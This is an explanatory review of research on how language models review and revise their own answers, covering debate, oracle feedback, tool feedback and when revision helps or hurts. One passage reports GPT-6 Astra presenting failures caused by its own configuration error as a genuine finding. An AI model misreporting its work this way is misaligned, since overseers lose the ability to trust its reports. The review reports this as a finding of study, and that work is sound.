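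In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a self-review ought to have caught. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as an important finding about the models. A fresh reviewer who saw only the written conclusions could easily have accepted them. To find the cause of the failures, the reviewer would also have needed the settings and the results of the individual runs.

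### Using a different model

Reviewing with a different model avoids the most obvious forms of self-preference and may add knowledge that the generator lacks. The added benefit is less clear when the review already takes place in a fresh context. In the code experiment, GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation with a resolution of 0.99, as did Claude Sonnet 4 when it rated GPT-5's patches. GPT-5's score left the second model almost no room to do better, so a harder task could give a different result.

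Models prefer answers from their own family, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from another developer. But a weaker model from another developer may raise false alarms more often than it removes errors, as the weakest reviewer of olympiad proofs did. Using a second developer also doesn't guarantee independence, because models from two companies missed the same error in the proof about elliptic curves.

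Chat software makes it easy to pass a whole conversation to a second model. Without a fresh context, that model reads the first one's arguments for the draft before it forms a judgement. For an independent opinion, it is better to give the reviewer the task, the draft and any evidence needed for checking, and leave out the argument over earlier versions.

### Groups of models

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. The researchers reported better reasoning and factual accuracy than with a single copy. The method resembles the exchange of arguments that human reasoning evolved for, according to Mercier and Sperber's theory.

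A single answer is too weak a comparison, however, because the debate starts with several answers and a simple vote among them may already be more accurate. Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

The copies have gained more than 8 percentage points without reading one another's answers. If each then adopts the majority answer, the group will be unanimous but right in exactly the same cases as before. Debate improves on voting only if copies switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones.

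Later comparisons suggest that this advantage is often small or absent. Huang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that voting beat debate on school mathematics when both methods used the same number of answers. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li compared the two on seven sets of questions and found that voting accounted for most of the gains attributed to debate. They also described debate mathematically. If $p_t$ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$, then in their model

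$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}\mid p_t]=p_t$$

Another round may change an agent's belief in either direction, but on average it brings the agent no closer to the right answer. This result follows from the model's assumptions about how agents influence one another, and it would not hold if one agent could supply a decisive check, such as adding up the two prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

Agents in a debate may also respond to who gave an answer rather than to the reasons for it. Song cites another 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues, in which removing speaker labels greatly reduced this bias. For one model, the gap between following another agent and keeping its own answer fell from 0.608 to 0.024. Labels had little effect on the security ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, but in a debate an agent has to choose between its own answer and someone else's, so labels may matter more there.

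Teams that divide up a job face a further problem, because each reviewer may check only one part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software projects either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one project, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance the cost of treatment against the danger of missing a case, and could not meet the targets for both. The main score, the share of sepsis cases the program caught, reflects how the agents made this trade-off, so a low score does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

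Programs written by teams of agents running Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases on average than programs written by a single agent. The researchers tried to close the gap with mutual critique, in which each programmer had to revise its part until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer could be a dedicated agent, another programmer or the manager. None of these arrangements reliably raised teams to the level of a single agent, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat sometimes helped, but not reliably.

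Records of the runs suggest that the gap arose because teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program on real data, discover the harm it could cause, or try to fix that harm once they had found it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis project, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for less of it in a second project, a news recommender.

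Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, worked better than most forms of review. This programmer could run the complete program and fix a fault anywhere in it, while an ordinary reviewer could only approve one part or send it back. The most reliable arrangement also included a written safety specification from the manager.

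## Turning feedback into a better draft

When a loop ends with a faulty answer, the critique may have been wrong or incomplete, or the reviser may have failed to act on a good one. The final score does not distinguish the two causes. An experimenter can separate them by having a program give every model a complete and correct list of faults, so that poor feedback cannot explain the failures that remain.

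### Revising with exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran this experiment with 19 models. They chose requirements that a program can check, in three families of 480 cases each:

- Exact length: the text must have a set number of words and keep certain words or phrases.
- Lexical: particular words must appear, in some cases at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
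- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences, and must either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault. The model then had up to eight revisions to produce a draft with none.

The length tasks show what a reviser has to do. If $W(y_t)$ is the number of words after $t$ revisions and $N$ is the target, the error is $d_t=W(y_t)-N$. A revision that changes the word count by $a_t$ leaves an error of

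$$d_{t+1}=d_t+a_t$$

so a perfect correction has $a_t=-d_t$. Suppose the target is 100 words and the text must keep the word "harbour". A run might go like this:

| Draft | Words | Error | Feedback | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | +12 | Delete 12 words | −9 |
| 1 | 103 | +3 | Delete 3 words | −7 |
| 2 | 96 | −4 | Add 4 words and restore "harbour" | +4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | None | |

The feedback is exact every time, but the second revision deletes a seven-word phrase when it needed to cut only three words, and it loses "harbour" as a result. The reviser has to count, choose what to cut and keep everything that was already right.

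Average success across the three families ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table shows the percentage of cases that selected models solved.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
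| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models solved almost everything, so the best systems no longer have trouble acting on exact feedback of this kind. The clearest evidence comes from the length tasks, where few first drafts met the target. Only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts met it, but the model had solved 63.0% of the cases after two revisions and 96.0% after four. On the compositional tasks, 96.5% of its first drafts already passed, which left little to revise.

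Differences in the first drafts do not explain the gaps between models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues had pairs of models revise identical drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B itself in 15.8%. Llama led by at least 42.5 percentage points in all six comparisons of this kind. But each model kept its own chat format, and in a separate comparison Llama solved 79.0% of the length tasks in its own format and 47.7% in a plain-text one. A model's apparent ability to revise therefore depends partly on how the software formats the conversation.

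Most runs that never succeeded produced an exact copy of an earlier draft (84.8% on length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks). In each task family, about half or more of the failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row. The software for the smaller models always chose the most probable token, which may encourage repetition, but random sampling made little difference to success in a check on 60 cases.

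Clearing the history helped only a little. When a run had begun to repeat itself, the researchers deleted all but the current draft and feedback. On selected length tasks, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. More revisions did not help much either. Of 144 failed runs that continued to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded. Software can easily detect a repeated draft, which is a reasonable signal to try another model or start again.

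### Critiques written with the answer in hand

A word count specifies exactly how large the correction should be. A critique of a mathematical solution usually leaves more of the work to the reviser, even when the critic has the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this with five models on nine sets of questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer and, where there was one, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer if the critique contained it. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its previous attempts and critiques in context. As in other loops with oracle feedback, accuracy could not fall, because models revised only wrong answers.

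Good critiques improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Yet every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback. The best models fell short by 15 to 25% on AIME and 3 to 8% on GPQA.

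The GPQA result is odd because each question has only four options. A program that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by the fourth attempt, but Maverick had reached only about 86% accuracy after ten rounds of being told it was wrong. The researchers also saw models repeat rejected answers on other multiple-choice questions, often going back to one or two options. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any the model had already given raised accuracy, but not to the target.

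The researchers call most of the remaining failures "feedback resistance". The term covers any failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, including cases where the model cannot carry out the correction. Inability seems the more likely explanation on one artificial task, multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base-16 arithmetic, where no model scored above 20%. On four question sets, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left unsolved, with and without extended reasoning, to resistance. The 100% figure was for AIME, a set of only 30 problems. The researchers found no clear link between failure and the model's initial confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

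*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varied how much feedback the reviser received. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. Each of the 34 models tested had five turns, including the first draft. In guided refinement, the models were told which criteria their answers had failed. In self-refinement, they received no feedback and could stop at any point.

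| Model | First draft | Turn 5, self-refinement | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.5 | 13.9 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Part of the gain from guided refinement may come from the criteria themselves. Language models wrote most of the checklists from a reference answer, so a failed item can reveal some of what the answer should contain. In another test, the models received the whole checklist but weren't told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro still rose to 75.8%, so much of its difficulty in self-refinement was in identifying what a complete answer required. When models received feedback on only half the criteria, they fixed those points but still had trouble with the rest.

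A model can be good at one kind of revision and bad at another. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B at correcting the length of a text (79.4% vs. 30.0%) but far worse at guided refinement (30.1% vs. 76.0%). Qwen had its reasoning mode switched on only in the second test, which may explain some of the reversal. More generally, the tasks require different abilities, since adding a missing legal argument takes knowledge, while cutting three words takes control over small edits.

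### Feedback from tests, searches and notes

In ordinary use, nobody has a complete list of faults or a critic that knows the answer, but software can still supply new information. In Self-Debug (Chen et al., 2023), a model writes a program, software runs it, and the model reads the result and rewrites the code. For example, a function that calculates averages might stop with a division-by-zero error when the list is empty. The error message identifies the operation that failed, so the model can add a rule for empty lists. If the new code passes the test, that is good evidence that it handles empty lists, but not that it handles untested inputs. Later coding agents, such as SWE-agent (2024), apply the same cycle of running and rewriting to larger software projects.

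CRITIC, which Gou and colleagues published in the same year, extends the idea to other tools, including search engines. The model checks its draft with a tool and bases its critique on the results. This can correct a mistake that rereading cannot, such as a wrong date that the model learned in training. The model still has to choose a useful query and decide whether to trust what it finds.

In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, also from 2023, an agent tries a task, receives a result, and writes a note about what went wrong. It reads its notes before the next attempt, so it can change its behaviour without any change to its weights. The note only interprets the result, which is where the new information comes from.

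The distinction matters when the model has to judge the result itself. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani et al., 2026) tested a version of Reflexion in which the model evaluated its own answers to five kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem. After one revision, average accuracy fell from 30% to 23% for GPT-4o mini and from 69% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1, and stayed at 34% for GPT-4o. This is a harsh test of Reflexion, because its notes have little chance to accumulate in a single revision.

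The Self-Thought method replaces the critique with a structured restatement of the task that lists its variables and constraints. The model then solves the problem again with the restatement in context. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 30% to 54%, mostly because of large gains on an arithmetic puzzle and word sorting, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 69% to 72%. Some drafts fail because the model misread the task, and a list of faults in the draft may not correct the misreading.

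When a tool supplies feedback, the content of its message can make a large difference. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models play 50 text-based games with at most four calls to the model. A program rejected invalid moves with either an ordinary error report or a fuller message giving the location of the fault, the value found there and the alternatives the game would accept. The fuller message raised success by 44 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and by 42 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, since the location and value alone did little better than the ordinary error report. Such a list goes beyond critique because it rules out most of the wrong moves. Developers can provide one only when the software can determine which moves are allowed.

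### A detailed critique or another attempt

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has argued that the critique itself often contributes little. They attribute better answers to having enough attempts and a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. They mostly tested this on planning, where a program can check every answer. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a hand rearranges blocks one at a time. Each action has preconditions. For example, to pick up a block, the hand must be empty and nothing may be on top of the block. A plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold when the hand performs it and the last action reaches the goal.

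In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these problems. It solved 40% in one attempt, 55% when it criticised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88% when a checking program called VAL provided the feedback. GPT-4 was a poor checker, and had accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans left after self-critique. The researchers also varied the detail of VAL's feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when told only whether its plan was valid, and 43 when also told either the first error or all the errors. The researchers concluded that detail had little effect. The six-problem difference could be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a useful effect.

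The group's next study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), compared feedback with simply trying again. The researchers gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. The other two kinds were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects. For fresh attempts, the software resent the original prompt, without any history, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage solved.

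| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker: right or wrong only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker: first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker: all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checker, 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Checker, 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

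Three of the four columns support the group's argument. Adding detail to the feedback made almost no difference, and 25 fresh attempts did better than any form of feedback. Each fresh attempt can also use fewer tokens, because the prompt does not grow with each failure. Self-critique did badly on graph colouring because GPT-4, as the checker, rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

Blocksworld is an exception. Telling GPT-4 the first error in its plan raised success from 60% to 87%, while even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. The fresh attempts evidently kept failing on problems that GPT-4 could solve with a specific critique. This is probably because the first error also shows which part of the plan still works. All the actions before it can be carried out, so the model can keep them and replan from there. In graph colouring, by contrast, recolouring one point to remove a clash can easily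 create another clash next to it.

Stechly and colleagues also doubt that checking an answer should be easier than producing one. The expected difference is in the number of steps an algorithm needs, which they argue is irrelevant if a language model mostly retrieves something close to text it has seen. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues provide evidence against this in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to check its own plans one action at a time by finding the action's preconditions, deciding whether they held, and writing down the resulting state. With five such checks and a majority vote, success on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, compared with 91.5% with feedback from a checking program.

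The procedure mattered more than the request for a critique. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, the step-by-step check with the rules in the prompt raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the rules lowered this to 74.4%, and removing the three steps as well lowered it to 64.0%. A general request to verify the plan by reasoning gave 57.5%, hardly better than the first attempt. In effect, Gemini was carrying out the checking program's algorithm in words. This contradicts the claim that a model cannot check its own work, but it agrees with the group's view that reliable checking produces most of the gain. The method also depends on explicit rules, which a legal essay or a business plan does not have.

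Other work also favours detailed feedback. In *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026), a model that planned the search for solutions to two optimisation problems did better when it was given information on how the search had progressed than when it was given only feedback on the solutions. Detailed feedback can also help during training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) reports that Llama 3 gained 5 to 15 percentage points more from detailed feedback on its plans than from feedback only on whether they were valid.

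A critique can help a model fix a fault without leading to a correct answer. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested models that work with images, comparing revisions guided by pictures of the fault in a plan with fresh attempts. The first revision removed the fault in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 for a fresh attempt, so the pictures clearly directed the revision. But 132 of those 175 revised plans failed somewhere else. With up to 40,000 tokens per puzzle for each method, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and picture feedback solved 39.1%, a difference well within chance.

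## When a second attempt should replace the first

A revision can fix one fault and introduce another, so it is not necessarily better than the draft. In ordinary use, people may not know which answer is right. The best guide is then how often revision has improved responses to similar questions with known answers, and how often it has made them worse.

### Four outcomes and a break-even point

A right draft can stay right or turn wrong, and a wrong draft can turn right or stay wrong. The recovery rate, $R$, is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right. The harm rate, $H$, is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. If a share $A$ of the drafts are right to begin with, accuracy changes by

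$$\Delta=(1-A)R-AH$$

The first term counts the repaired answers and the second the spoiled ones. Setting $\Delta>0$ and solving for $A$ shows when revision helps:

$$A<\frac{R}{R+H}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Above it, revision lowers accuracy even if the model repairs wrong answers at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones, because so few of the first answers are wrong.

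Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these outcomes for 29 open-weight models that revised their answers without outside feedback. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school arithmetic (GSM8K), and judging whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause).

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 230 of 1,319 drafts right. Revision spoiled 44 of them, a harm rate of 19.1%, and repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong drafts, a recovery rate of 35.0%. Accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. The break-even point for these rates is about 65%. If 80% of the drafts had been right, the same rates would have produced a loss of about 8 points:

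$$0.20\times0.350-0.80\times0.191\approx-0.083$$

The table compares this case with three others from the study. All figures are percentages except the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Model and task | Drafts right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 64.6 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92.0 | +6.5 |
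| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 93.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 86.5 | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B had the same recovery rate as the smaller Llama and a much lower harm rate, but revision still reduced its accuracy because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

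A better model may also have a lower recovery rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. If this holds generally, the break-even point falls as drafts improve, unless the harm rate also falls.

### When a gain comes from formatting

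The 25.5-point gain should be treated with caution, because 17.4% is a very low score for Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic. Other models in the study also had unusually low first-draft scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7%, although another team recorded 91.9% for its chat version on the same benchmark. At least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs limited each answer to 256 tokens, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not parse it. Some of the "recoveries" may therefore come from first drafts that were unfinished or in the wrong format.

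Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect by separating changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the program could read an answer. In 12 tests where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting generally affected accuracy more than changes between readable answers did. It could make the revision look better or worse than the draft, depending on which was harder for the program to read.

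They also had the models give a readable answer based on reasoning they had already written. In 14 tests, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect among readable pairs, those in which the program could read both the first and the revised answer. Two very large models gained as much as 27.5 points from revision, but the net change among readable pairs was zero in all five of their tests. Experimenters should therefore check how many first answers the program failed to read before they credit a model with better reasoning.

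### Confidence, critique and the wording of the request

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe the same two rates as separate abilities. Confidence is the share of right answers that a model keeps, $1-H$, and critique is the share of wrong answers that it corrects, $R$. Here confidence refers to what the model does with its answer, not to how sure it says it is. Accuracy after revision is a weighted sum of the two:

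$$A_{\text{new}}=A(1-H)+(1-A)R$$

The 11 models tested were generally much better at keeping right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Some rarely changed their answers. DeepSeek-7B kept 98.7% of its right answers on the multiple-choice collection MMLU but corrected only 1.3% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo kept 88.4% and corrected 49.6%, but its accuracy still fell by 2 points because 84.3% of its first answers were right, so it had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

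Changing the request tended to improve one ability and weaken the other. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, where 71.0% of its first answers were right. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Request | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% |
| Encourage confidence in right answers | 32.9% | 6.5% | 75.9% |
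| Ask for errors | 47.9% | 22.3% | 69.1% |

Asking a model to find errors fixed a few more wrong answers than repeating the question did, but it also changed almost three times as many right answers to wrong ones. As a result, the second attempt lost 2 points instead of gaining 7. A request to find errors implies that there are some, which may be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer.

Zhang compared five follow-up requests on BoolQ, giving 11 models the same first answers each time. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral request to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage contradicted it. Pressing the models to switch increased the loss of correct answers more than the correction of wrong ones. Stav and colleagues gave their critic similarly neutral instructions, telling it to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was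 wrong, and to report an error only if it could identify a specific one.

### Repeating the revision

If one round of revision raises accuracy, another may raise it further, but by less. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if the recovery and harm rates stay the same in every round. After $t$ rounds, accuracy is

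$$A_t=U-(1-R-H)^t(U-A_0),\qquad U=\frac{R}{R+H}$$

The limit $U$ is the break-even point. If the rates for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K stayed constant across rounds, accuracy would rise from 17.4% to 43% after one round, 55% after two and 60% after three, and level off near 65%. With the same rates, a model that started at 80% would fall towards 65%. Under this assumption, if the first round lowers accuracy, more rounds cannot restore it to its starting level.

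The formula closely fitted five rounds of revision in tests with eight models. Each round repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer, which makes constant rates more plausible. Oracle feedback sets $H$ to zero, so the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. But accuracy levelled off well short of that in the experiments with critiques written from the known answer. A likely reason is that the early rounds fix the easier errors, leaving those with a lower recovery rate.

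### The early dispute

In 2023, several papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues showed that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, had relied on oracle feedback. Without it, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-correction. The accuracy of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The researchers also tried three wordings of the feedback request with GPT-4 Turbo, and none raised its accuracy above that of its first answers.

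They argued that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. In addition, the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions often look relevant, and a request to reconsider can push a model towards one of them.

Weak first prompts had exaggerated other gains, such as Self-Refine's gain on a task that requires text to include a long list of concepts. With a clearer first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revising it with the original feedback prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

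Kamoi and colleagues turned these criticisms into conditions for a fair test in 2024. They distinguish three questions that earlier papers had often run together:

- Can a model improve its best possible first answer by itself?
- Can it do so with outside information?
- Is the final answer better than one from another method?

A first answer is the best the model can give only if the model had the same instructions, tools and training for it as for the revision. Any use of the known answer makes a test unrealistic. To decide when a second attempt should replace the first, researchers must also compare revision with strong alternatives, not just with the model's first answer.

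By these standards, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction did work on some tasks unusually well suited to it, when reliable outside feedback was available, and after large-scale fine-tuning. The poor first answers in Zhang's GSM8K experiment would probably fail the first condition, so the large gain for Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence against this conclusion.

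Later results were less negative. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose in 24 of 33 model-task combinations and never fell by more than 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 2.7 points on GSM8K, where Huang and colleagues had found a small loss for a version of the same model. Yang and colleagues only asked the question again, so the difference may be due as much to the request as to the model. Severe failures still occur. In Zhang's study, Devstral-2-123B, a large open model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. That is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the cause was probably unreadable answers or systematic switching rather than poor reading.

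Reasoning models do much of their checking within the first answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate revision to repair. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra correction steps brought only marginal gains for such models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training can sometimes recover from an inserted error within a single response. Revision can still bring large gains in some cases, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's 18-point gain on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check. Training can also lower the harm rate directly.

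### Rules for when to revise

Revising only the doubtful drafts could keep most of the recoveries while avoiding much of the harm. Suppose a rule sends a share $s_w$ of the wrong drafts and a share $s_r$ of the right ones for revision. If the recovery and harm rates are the same for the selected drafts as for the rest, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-A)s_wR-As_rH$$

which is positive when

$$\frac{s_w}{s_r}>\frac{AH}{(1-A)R}$$

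With 80% of drafts right and Llama-3.1-8B's rates, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so the rule must select wrong drafts at more than 2.2 times the rate at which it selects right ones. A rule that selected 60% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones would turn the 8-point loss into a gain of about 1 point.

Zhang trained rules of this kind for individual models and tasks. The rules used features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, its length and whether the program could read it. A useful rule has to beat both keeping every draft and revising every draft. The table gives accuracy in percent.

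| Model and task | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, revision hurt results without the rule and improved them with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, revision itself produced nearly all the gain. On Corr2Cause, the rule blocked so many good revisions that revising every answer would have been much better.

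Zhang also had a program choose among the three policies for each model and task. The chosen policy did worse than keeping the drafts in 10 of 82 settings. Zhang calls these results and those for the learned rules exploratory because, for some of them, the surviving records do not show that the test questions were separate from those used to develop the rule.

Chen and colleagues were less optimistic about using a model's confidence to choose between its first and second answers. Their smallest models changed many answers, but the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Confidence was a better guide in the larger models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters, but these changed too few readable answers for the choice to matter. Only one combination of model and task came close to benefiting, and its gain on held-out questions was negligible.

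A more elaborate rule can also determine what kind of second attempt to make. *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to track how a model's confidence changes over its reasoning. The network then accepts the answer, has the model recheck it or has the model try a different approach. The full pattern of confidence is more informative than its starting level, because on average wrong solutions began with slightly higher confidence than right ones and ended with lower confidence.

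When the network's output clearly favoured stopping, the answer was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for all the solutions analysed. The method used about 2.7 rounds per problem and roughly matched a vote among as many as 512 answers. But voting usually gains most from the first few answers, so most of the 512 probably added little.

### Refining or resampling

Revision should be judged on how much computation it uses as well as its effect on accuracy. The same computation could generate several independent answers and select the most common one, a method called self-consistency. In the GSM8K test by Huang and colleagues, self-consistency reached 88.2% accuracy and debate reached 83.0%, with nine answers for each method.

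*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the comparison more exact by counting every token each method generated, including critiques. The experiment tested three Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table gives percent accuracy for one answer, three rounds of Self-Refine, and a vote using the same number of generated tokens as Self-Refine.

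| Model size and task | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine used five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, but in five of the six settings it had exactly the same accuracy, so any answers it fixed were offset by answers it broke. In 36 comparisons with voting at equal compute, the methods Mirzaei tested were never reliably better and were reliably worse in 10. On the smallest model, Reflexion never revised anything because the model labeled all its answers correct.

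Mirzaei also tested judgement separately by having each model pick the best of eight answers and comparing its choice with a vote among the same eight. Voting beat the model's own choice by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the largest, the difference was 1 to 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A stronger model might judge even better, so these results should not be applied to current frontier models.

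*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models' independent and successive solutions to competition mathematics and coding problems, using equal numbers of each. Independent solutions again did better, with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Choosing among the successive solutions by vote or a similar method did not close the gap. The longer context did not seem to matter either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged. The main cause appeared to be a lack of exploration. When the models were given earlier solutions, they reasoned for less time and wrote more similar answers. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument twice in a row and answered 147 both times, when the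 correct answer was 735.

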